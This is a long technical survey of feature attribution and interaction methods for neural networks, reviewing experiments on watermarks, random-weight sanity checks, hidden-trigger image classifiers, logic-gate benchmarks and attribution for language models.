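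Whether −3 is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature without that relation should not count as important. By that standard, $x_2$ should score zero, but a zero would misdescribe the model, because its output falls by 1 whenever $x_2$ rises by 1. The score of −3 is right for someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it would mislead a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease.

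A watermark can also be a suppressor. If it lies across a dog's ear, it changes the ear's pixel values, and a network that recognises the watermark can correct for the change. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, warn that "fixing" such a network could make it less accurate for no good reason. They also mention models that predict reoffending, which might use race only to remove its influence from the prediction. A high score for race would not show whether a model was doing this or discriminating.

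### The watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues investigated what makes attribution methods highlight a watermark. They trained convolutional networks on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, the watermark, a pale translucent logo, appeared near the top of 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. In the no-watermark setting, none of the training pictures had it. They trained 25 networks in each setting, one for each combination of five random data splits and five random initializations.

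They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table shows the results as AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training setting | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
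| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The performance of the networks from the confounded setting fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue. The pictures were otherwise similar, so the drop shows that these networks relied on the watermark. The balanced networks' performance did not drop when the watermark's distribution changed.

An attribution method that reflected what the networks had learned should treat these two groups very differently. To find out, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, and Deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps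 only its positive parts. For each heatmap they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average } |\phi_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average } |\phi_i| \text{ over all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark's area has, on average, twice the importance of a typical pixel in the picture. For the dog pictures, two of the methods gave these averages:

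| Training setting | Integrated Gradients, with / without watermark | LRP-αβ, with / without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.80 / 1.11 | 1.94 / 1.00 |
| Balanced | 1.64 / 1.04 | 1.62 / 0.97 |
| No watermark | 2.31 / 1.20 | 2.87 / 1.15 |

Adding the watermark to a picture raised the importance of that area in every setting, most of all for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, gave 1.58 with the watermark and 1.05 without it.

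Clark and colleagues also found that the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these values ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained 2% or 3%. Someone looking at a single heatmap could easily tell that the picture had a watermark, but could hardly tell whether the network had learned to use it as a clue. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

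A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. For networks that had learned to use lightness as a clue, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer informative, an even clearer sign of reliance. But every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures than in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness.

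### How far the result goes

The high values for networks that never saw a watermark in training are weak evidence against the methods, even though they look like the most damning result. These networks had no chance to learn to ignore watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a heatmap that highlights it may correctly show that effect. However, the high values do show that we can't infer from a highlighted watermark that the network learned to use it as a clue.

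The comparison between the confounded and balanced networks is stronger evidence, but it depends on absolute values. For example, two watermark pixels might have scores of +3 and +3 in one network, both pushing the output towards "dog", and +3 and −3 in another, where they cancel out. The watermark affects the two networks very differently, but the average absolute score is 3 in both. A balanced network that corrects for the watermark might well produce large scores of opposite signs. Clark and colleagues took absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, so we can't tell from their results whether the signs would have distinguished the two groups.

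For some methods, the signs of the scores contain part of the answer. The two copies of a picture have the same baseline, so by completeness the sums of their signed Integrated Gradients scores differ by exactly as much as the watermark changed the output. That change should usually be larger for a confounded network, and should favour "dog". But the difference in scores need not fall on the watermark's own pixels, and anyone who has both copies can get the same total by subtracting one output from the other.

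The percentages are also easy to misread. Adding a watermark changes that part of a picture drastically, while going from an even split to 80% against 20% changes the training data less, so a starker contrast in training might have explained more of the variation. When the comparison included all three settings, training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation. Much of that came from the networks that had never seen a watermark, which gave it the highest scores, the opposite of what the usual reading of a heatmap would suggest. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty and information about the label both play some part.

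Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly follow salience, the degree to which something stands out. A further experiment suggests a more exact description for some methods. They reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well as before, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients in the confounded and balanced settings. These three methods multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline of zero, or do something similar. A pale watermark is far from zero under the usual encoding but near it under the reversed one. The heatmaps from these methods therefore partly reflect the numbers that encode the picture, which may not match what stands out to a person.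 Deconvolution and LRP-αβ highlighted the watermark under both encodings, as an edge detector would.

All these results come from one type of small network, with the methods at their default settings. The methods might work better on other architectures, but a user couldn't know that in advance.

### The horse and the watermark

Attribution methods owe part of their reputation to a 2019 study. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that is not a neural network, which had been trained to distinguish horses from cars. The heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than in the other. Many people took this as proof that the method can reveal what a model has learned.

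Clark and colleagues applied the same versions of the method, with the same settings, to neural networks, and found that it strongly highlighted the watermark whether or not the watermark was a clue to the class. The original classifier was of a different type, but its heatmap for a horse might have looked much the same if the watermark had been equally common in images of cars. The diagnosis was sound because someone, prompted by the heatmap, counted the watermarks in each class.

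That is still useful. A false alarm wastes little time if the engineer checks every highlight with a count or an edited picture. A clue that the heatmap fails to highlight is more dangerous because nobody will think to check it, and the same method can miss the same watermark when the encoding is reversed.

### Networks with random weights

In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, proposed a simple test for heatmaps of images. The test is to compute a heatmap for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends very little on what the network learned.

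They applied the test to Inception v3, a large image classifier, and to smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothes. In Inception v3, they randomised one block of layers after another from the top down. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Both methods' heatmaps stayed almost the same, even with every weight randomised.

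With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after many blocks of weights were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are noise. This is another reason for caution about the watermark study's use of absolute values, which discards the sign of each score, the part of the heatmap that responded most to the network's weights.

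In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. The heatmaps changed, particularly in their signs, but with Integrated Gradients the shape of the digit was still clear enough that an analyst could have mistaken the heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

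They also worked out why some heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector. Take a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the picture, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The slope for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q \, w_{pq}$$

Here $N(p)$ is the set of nine units whose filter covers pixel $p$, $w_{pq}$ is the filter weight between pixel $p$ and unit $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if unit $q$ is active and 0 otherwise. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same slope. At an edge, only some are active, so the slope changes. The edge therefore shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

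*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the result of the random-weights test depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a method may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one, and the test can't show whether the trained network's heatmap is right only by accident. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to name only one of them. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had to name, and their heatmaps for a random network looked different. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks.

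### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A method can pass the random-weights test and still produce wrong heatmaps. Grad-CAM passed, but *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau) shows that it can highlight parts of a picture that have no influence on the output.

Researchers built an image classifier and blocked its view of a strip at the bottom of each picture, 54 pixels or 24% of the height, by permanently setting to zero all the weights that would carry information from there to the output. The network still learned to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The right answer was among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. The researchers then made pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same category in the blocked strip.

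Any importance a heatmap assigns to the strip is an error. The researchers measured this error as the size of the heatmap inside the strip divided by the size of the whole heatmap, where "size" is the square root of the sum of squared values. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score about 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22% to 23%, and five related methods scored between 18% and 33%. EigenCAM scored 52% to 56%, which is worse than the uniform heatmap.

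This happens because Grad-CAM averages the slopes across each feature map. The true slopes in the blocked strip are zero, but the strip still gets each map's average weight, so it can light up wherever the map is active. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simple network with more than 20 filters and random weights, that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including the blocked half. The minimum they derived grows with the brightness of the spot. HiResCAM, which multiplies each value in a feature map by the slope at its own position, scored exactly 0 in the comparison.

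### Networks that must use a known feature

A blocked strip tests only whether a method highlights places that don't matter. Researchers have also built tasks that force a network to use a particular feature, so they can test whether a method highlights the places that do matter.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, drew small pictures containing up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose the labels so that a network had to follow a particular rule, and checked that it did by adding and removing objects. They counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that mattered.

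Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded on average with rules about one object, such as "output 1 if the large box is present". This is the clearest success in this literature. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not succeed, even though the plain gradient had passed the random-weights test. Even the better methods got worse as the pictures included more irrelevant objects. Only one version of DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that works with differences from a baseline, succeeded with every combination of objects.

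Kim and colleagues also tried five rules that involve several objects. Under one of them, the small box determines the output if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. Every method performed worse under these rules. Across all five, a method succeeded with every combination of objects in only one case. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods, highlighted nearly every object in the picture whatever the rule, and sometimes gave the large box the most importance in networks that ignored it. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method fell far short of the threshold in its worst case, even under the rules about one object.

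In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned labels to photographs of birds, then altered every picture in one class with a watermark, a blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Because the labels were random, a network could do well only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For those networks, attribution methods should have assigned nearly all the importance to the altered area.

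No method achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its scores on areas that made up 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. It did best with watermarks. The methods often did worse on pictures without the watermark, where the network chose the other class because the watermark was absent and there was nothing to highlight. Zhou and colleagues also tested fainter alterations that the networks still used. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as the watermarks became harder to see, and no method was reliable for faint alterations, which are the ones an engineer most needs help finding. The researchers recommend first trying a method on a network that is certain to use a known feature.

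Image classifiers with hidden triggers are a harder test. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) inserted small patches into a few training pictures and changed the labels. After training, a smiley face anywhere in a picture made the classifier label the picture "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The researchers then ran 16 attribution methods on pictures containing these patches and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location.

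Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. It slides a blank square over the picture and records how much the output changes, which is close to testing the classifier directly. LIME, the plain gradient and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. Their measure compares a heatmap with the whole patch, so a method scores worse if it highlights only the smiley's mouth, even though the classifier might use only the mouth and highlighting it would be enough to alert an engineer. But the test supplies a picture containing the trigger, which engineers looking for real hidden flaws seldom have.

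### Finding a clue nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the engineer doesn't know that there is a spurious clue to find. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a sign of one class. They counted a network as relying on the clue if adding it to pictures of other classes changed the network's answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks whose answers changed this way less than 10% of the time.

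If the engineer knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, the methods did highlight it. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal heatmap showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. Stripes gave similar results. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the engineer knew what to look for.

But the methods also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.71 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 in those that did not. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 and 0.77. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46, but an engineer with only one network would have nothing to compare its heatmap with. These false alarms came four years before the watermark study, and they don't depend on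 networks that had to correct for the tag.

An engineer who does not know about the tag may well look only at pictures without it. On such pictures, heatmaps for the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, except with guided backpropagation. But separately trained networks often produce different heatmaps anyway, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown clue.

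They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a false clue, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible false clues. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw TCAV results instead of heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

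## Scoring features that matter only in combination

Kim and colleagues found that every attribution method they tested did worse when a network's rule involved several objects. One reason is that a method can give the same scores to the features of very different models, such as one that multiplies two features and one that averages them.

Consider four models that each take two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The fourth model outputs the average of the two inputs. The input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$, so masking a feature sets it to 0. As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

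| Model | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Shapley value of each feature | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose a model has two features, both equal to 1, and masking a feature sets it to 0. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the model computes AND, OR or the average, so the values cannot show whether the output depends on having both features, depends on having at least one, or averages the two. If the model computes XOR, both features score 0, the same as features the model doesn't use, even though masking either one changes the output from 0 to 1. They score 0 because a feature raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, and Shapley values average the two effects.

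The pair term in the last column tells all four models apart:

$$v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction term for two features is the effect of adding feature 1 when feature 2 is present, minus its effect when feature 2 is absent. If the features don't interact, the two effects are equal and the term is zero.

### What the sign of a pair term means

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) follows the usual reading, in which a positive value indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. This reading works for AND and OR but not for XOR, whose term is negative, like OR's, even though its features are not redundant.

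Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out a subtler ambiguity. An OR model at $(1, 1)$ and an AND model at $(1, 0)$ can have the same pair term. Suppose we replace an absent feature with 0 or 1 at random, and average the outputs:

| Model and input | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Shapley value of feature 1 | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
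| OR at (1, 1) | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| AND at (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/4 |

In both cases, feature 1 raises the output by 1/4 when it is alone and has no effect when feature 2 is present. In the OR model, feature 2 already makes the output 1. In the AND model, feature 2 is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at feature 2 alone, which raises the output in the OR model and lowers it in the AND model.

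Oh uses this comparison to label individual features. The labels include "redundant" for the OR case, "gated" for the AND case, and "reversed" for a feature whose effect changes direction, as in XOR. In tests with known answers, interaction values alone never distinguished redundancy from gating, while the labels identified them 74% to 76% of the time. On real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The labels worked about as well when Oh computed interactions another way, using Shapley interaction values.

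### Larger groups

The pair term generalises to groups of any size. The Harsanyi dividend of a group $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when all of its members are present:

$$h(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} \, v(T)$$

For a pair, this is the formula above. No information is lost, because adding up the dividends of all the groups inside $S$ gives back $v(S)$. Shapley values lose information because they split each dividend equally among the group's members:

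$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{h(S)}{|S|}$$

In XOR, each feature has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −2, so each feature ends up with $1 - 1 = 0$.

A complete list of dividends has $2^d$ entries, and even a simple rule can make almost all of them nonzero. An AND of ten features has one nonzero dividend, while an OR of ten features has 1,023, which are +1 for groups of odd size and −1 for groups of even size. A long list of interactions may therefore mean only that the rule is awkward to express as a sum of ANDs, not that the model is complicated.

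### Summaries that stop at pairs

Most methods therefore report scores only for small groups, often just single features and pairs. They differ in how they handle the dividends of larger groups.

The Shapley interaction index averages the pair term over every group $T$ of other features that might already be present:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|! \, (d - |T| - 2)!}{(d-1)!} \, \big[ v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T) \big]$$

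The weights make every size of $T$ count equally. The index keeps the ordinary Shapley values as its scores for single features. Those already add up to the whole change in output, so adding the scores for pairs usually makes the total wrong.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restored completeness. Its score for a single feature is that feature's effect when nothing else is present. Its score for a pair is the average of the pair term over random orderings of the features, where $T$ is the set of features that come before both members of the pair. This splits the dividend of any larger group equally among the pairs inside it.

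*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the weighted surrogate that yields Shapley values by adding a term for each pair of features. It keeps the same weights, so completeness still holds. Under those weights, the result is the best approximation to the model that uses only single features and pairs.

All three methods are linear, treat interchangeable features alike and give no interaction score to a feature the model ignores. For single features, Shapley values are the only scores that have these properties and also satisfy completeness. As *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes, the same four properties don't determine a unique score for interactions, so each method adds a further requirement, and none of these is obviously the right one.

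An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. Let $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 12\,x_1x_2x_3$, where 12 is one possible value for a constant they leave open. With every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 15.

| Method | Each single feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 4 | 15 |
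| Faith-Shap | −1 | 6 | 15 |

Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative score, although adding a feature never lowers the output. Shapley-Taylor does better here because it gives each feature a score of 1, which is what the feature contributes by itself.

Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample in which Shapley-Taylor does worse than Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, but every pair in the group reduces it by 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the payoff. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, so it must give each pair +0.1 to reach the right total. These positive scores wrongly suggest that people help each other. If each pair reduced the payoff by 0.2 instead, the full group's payoff and every Shapley-Taylor score would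 be 0.

Stopping at pairs also brings back the original problem one level up. Here are the scores for three models with three inputs, all equal to 1:

| Model | Faith-Shap, single / pair | Shapley-Taylor, single / pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 1/3 / 0 | 1/3 / 0 |
| Majority (at least two are 1) | 1/3 / 0 | 0 / 1/3 |
| AND of all three | −1/6 / 1/2 | 0 / 1/3 |

Faith-Shap gives a majority vote the same scores as an average, and Shapley-Taylor gives it the same scores as an AND. The three functions can be told apart by the dividend for all three features together, which is 0 for the average, −2 for the majority vote and 1 for the AND.

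### Pair scores for smooth models

Integrated Hessians extends Integrated Gradients to pairs. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe it as applying the method twice. The first application gives each feature a score, and that score is itself a function of the input, so a second application can divide it among the features. For two different features, the result is

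$$\phi_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 st \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + st(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, ds \, dt$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature varies as the other feature changes. It is zero everywhere if the two features contribute separately. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows that a feature's pair scores, including its score with itself, add up exactly to its Integrated Gradients score.

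That consistency means the formula can give credit to single features even when neither has any effect alone. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, $\phi_{12}$, $\phi_{21}$, $\phi_{11}$ and $\phi_{22}$ are each 1/4, so half of the output goes to the features individually. The formula also needs a smooth model. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the second derivative is zero on every piece, so researchers have to replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

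Butler and colleagues tested the method on a model fitted to 500 noisy samples of a function they had chosen that included products of two and of three features. The pair scores matched the interactions in the function. They also applied the method to house prices in Taipei. Three houses had different scores for single features but a similar pattern of interactions, in which distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude acted together.

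### The cost of looking for interactions

Like exact Shapley values, exact interaction scores require the model's output for all $2^d$ groups that can be formed from $d$ features. With 100 features, computing all these outputs is infeasible, and there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to score.

One shortcut is to look for interactions only among features that seem important. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to choose a few influential words and then scored pairs of them. This found a strong negation effect in the review "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", where the interaction accounted for 0.778 of the change in output. In a question-answering model, it matched "percentage" in a question with "percent" in the passage. But the shortcut can discard features that matter only in combination. Both inputs of an XOR have an Integrated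 Gradients score of zero, so neither would make the list. To avoid this, Oh ranks each feature by its interaction with all the others taken together and then examines pairs among the top 12. The ranking takes a number of runs proportional to the number of features.

Other methods estimate the scores from a sample of masked inputs. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the model's outputs on such a sample, then quickly compute the trees' exact interactions. On 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than the best earlier estimators, including a relative of SPEX, a method for language models. However, the trees only approximate the model, so their interactions may differ from the model's. More runs of the model can correct for this, but the correction adds sampling error. For groups of $k$ features,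 the correction's variance can grow in proportion to $d^{\,k-1}$, where $d$ is the total number of features. With a hundred times as many features, keeping the variance the same could require a hundred times as many runs for pairs and ten thousand times as many for groups of three. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

### Logical gates with known answers

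In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on networks trained to compute logical rules. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates, some with a single gate and others with several gates whose results fed into a final one. They generated every possible combination of inputs and trained small convolutional networks and transformers. The main results come from the networks that got every answer right, about three quarters of the total.

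Most of the datasets also included inputs that had no bearing on the answer. A score of zero does not always mean "irrelevant", and some methods scored these inputs well above zero, so Schwenke and Atzmueller counted a failure whenever an input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. For each method, they tried keeping negative scores, setting them to zero and taking their absolute values, and used whichever gave the fewest failures.

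Even so, the failure rate, averaged over the two possible answers, ranged from 26% for Integrated Gradients to 53% for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. KernelSHAP failed on 45% of examples and Grad-CAM on 46%. No method was fully reliable for any type of gate:

- On datasets with only AND gates, Integrated Gradients had the best average rank across all the study's measures.
- With only OR gates, the best was LRP-Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights (the numbers that determine how much it reads from each position) across its layers.
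- With only XOR gates, the best was feature permutation, which shuffles the values of one feature and records the effect. All the methods had trouble when XOR gates were involved.

Many methods also did worse when the answer depended on every input to a gate (as when an AND is true) than when one input was enough to determine it. Grad-CAM showed the opposite pattern.

The XOR result is what we would expect from the table at the start of this section. If the relevant inputs score close to zero, an irrelevant input can outrank them with a tiny score. Some of the other failures may be due more to the networks than to the methods. Even when a network always gives the right answer, its raw output can shift slightly with an irrelevant input, and a faithful method should reflect that shift. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that this is why KernelSHAP did badly even on simple rules.

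They also masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained new networks on what remained. The new networks were often more accurate than the remaining inputs could justify, apparently because they had learned to infer the answer from which inputs were masked. This could also inflate accuracy in a common test of faithfulness, which removes low-scoring features, retrains the network and takes high accuracy as a sign that the scores identified the right features.

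To see whether pair scores would help, Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged each method's scores over many examples and used the averages as weights in a simple classifier. One version used a weight for each input value, and another used a weight for each pair of values. With attention weights, the classifier agreed with the network 60% of the time using single values and 76% using pairs. With the estimation algorithm from *SHAP-IQ*, agreement rose from 53% to 61%.

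These gains are weak evidence that pair scores themselves help. Only four of the 14 methods produce pair scores. For the other ten, the researchers filled the table of pairs with copies of the single scores. Those ten methods improved by 8.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.6 for the four with real pair scores. Much of the benefit probably comes from recording which values occur together, which the table does whatever scores it contains.

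Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that XOR is rare in practice, since recognising an object in a picture mostly involves ANDs and ORs. That may be true of objects, but comparisons often have the form of an XOR. If two blocks can each be red or green, "the blocks are different colours" is true when exactly one is red.

### Asking about "not AND bad"

Symbolic XAI, a framework by Schnake and colleagues, lets the user choose which combinations of features to score. For the sentence "That was not bad", a user might ask how much of the positive rating depends on "not" and "bad" together, and how much on either word without the other.

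The method first splits the output into a sum of terms $\mu_L$, one for each group of words $L$. One way is to run the model on masked copies of the sentence and compute the Harsanyi dividends. Another is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows relevance along paths through the network. In the second case, $\mu_L$ is the total relevance of all paths that pass through every word in $L$ and no other words.

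The user then writes a query using words, AND and NOT. For each group, the query is either true or false. "Not AND bad" is true for every group that contains both words, such as {not, bad} and {was, not, bad}. "Bad AND NOT not" is true for groups that contain "bad" but lack "not". The query's score is the sum of the terms for which it is true:

$$A(q) = \sum_{L} \mu_L \, \lambda_L(q)$$

Here $\lambda_L(q)$ is 1 if query $q$ is true for group $L$ and 0 otherwise. The user can also weight the terms. For example, dividing each term by the number of words in its group turns the scores for single words into Shapley values.

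With dividends and equal weights, many queries turn out to be simple experiments. The score for "NOT bad" (the absence of the word) is the model's output with "bad" masked. The score for "not AND bad" is

$$f(\text{all words}) - f(\text{without "not"}) - f(\text{without "bad"}) + f(\text{without either})$$

This is the pair term again, with the rest of the sentence left in place, so four runs are enough to compute it.

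For "That was not bad", Schnake and colleagues report a high score for "not AND bad" and low scores for each word without the other. But a low score for "bad AND NOT not" does not mean that the model would rate "That was bad" as neutral. Any competent sentiment model should rate it as negative. If the scores come from propagation, they divide up the output for the full sentence, and the model never processes the shorter one.

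The framework can also search for the query that best fits the terms, meaning the one with the highest correlation between $\lambda(q)$ and $\mu$. To keep the search manageable, Schnake and colleagues computed terms only for groups of up to four features. They tried the search on reviews with a contrast, such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so," for which the best query was "delightfully AND NOT (strange it is)". In 36 such sentences, the best queries usually required words after "but" and excluded words before it.

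This suggested that the model largely ignores the first half of these sentences, so the researchers tested the idea by deleting that half. On 410 sentences, accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%. This test is more convincing than the correlation because it checks the model directly on sentences outside the original 36. However, similar accuracy does not prove that the model treats each sentence as it did before.

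The method also did better than layer-wise relevance propagation at finding the words whose removal changed the output most. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because it took earlier removals into account when choosing each word, while the other methods ranked all the words once at the start.

Schnake and colleagues correctly note that AND and NOT are enough to express any logical relationship between features, but a query can only combine facts about which features are present or absent. It cannot specify their position, order or role. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so every query is true for the same groups of words in both sentences. The scores may differ because the model may respond differently to the two sentences, but no query can specify who bites whom. Similarly, "handle AND spout" is true of a teapot picture whichever side the handle is on.

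A score can depend on a relation that is not part of its query. Schnake and colleagues studied a model that predicts the energy of a molecule as a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another. The score for "oxygen AND hydrogen" closely followed a standard formula for how the energy between two atoms depends on the distance between them, but the score for the oxygen atom alone did not. The query stayed the same throughout, and the researchers could connect its score with distance only because they already had a formula to compare it with.

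## Attribution in language models that combine facts and reason in steps

An attribution method can divide a sentiment classifier's numerical output among the words, but a language model answers a question with text, which has to be turned into a number first. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) run the model on the full prompt, run it again with part of the prompt missing, and convert both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. They use the similarity of the two embeddings as the number to explain. A common alternative is to keep the original answer fixed and record the probability, usually as a logarithm, that the model assigns to it when part of the prompt is missing.

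Comparing the answers' embeddings can lead to different attributions than measuring the probability of the original answer. If removing one symptom changes the answer from "The patient probably has malaria" to "The patient probably has dengue", the embeddings may stay close because the sentences are so alike, while the probability of the original answer may fall sharply. But that probability covers every word of the answer, so part of the prompt can be credited for influencing the wording rather than the diagnosis.

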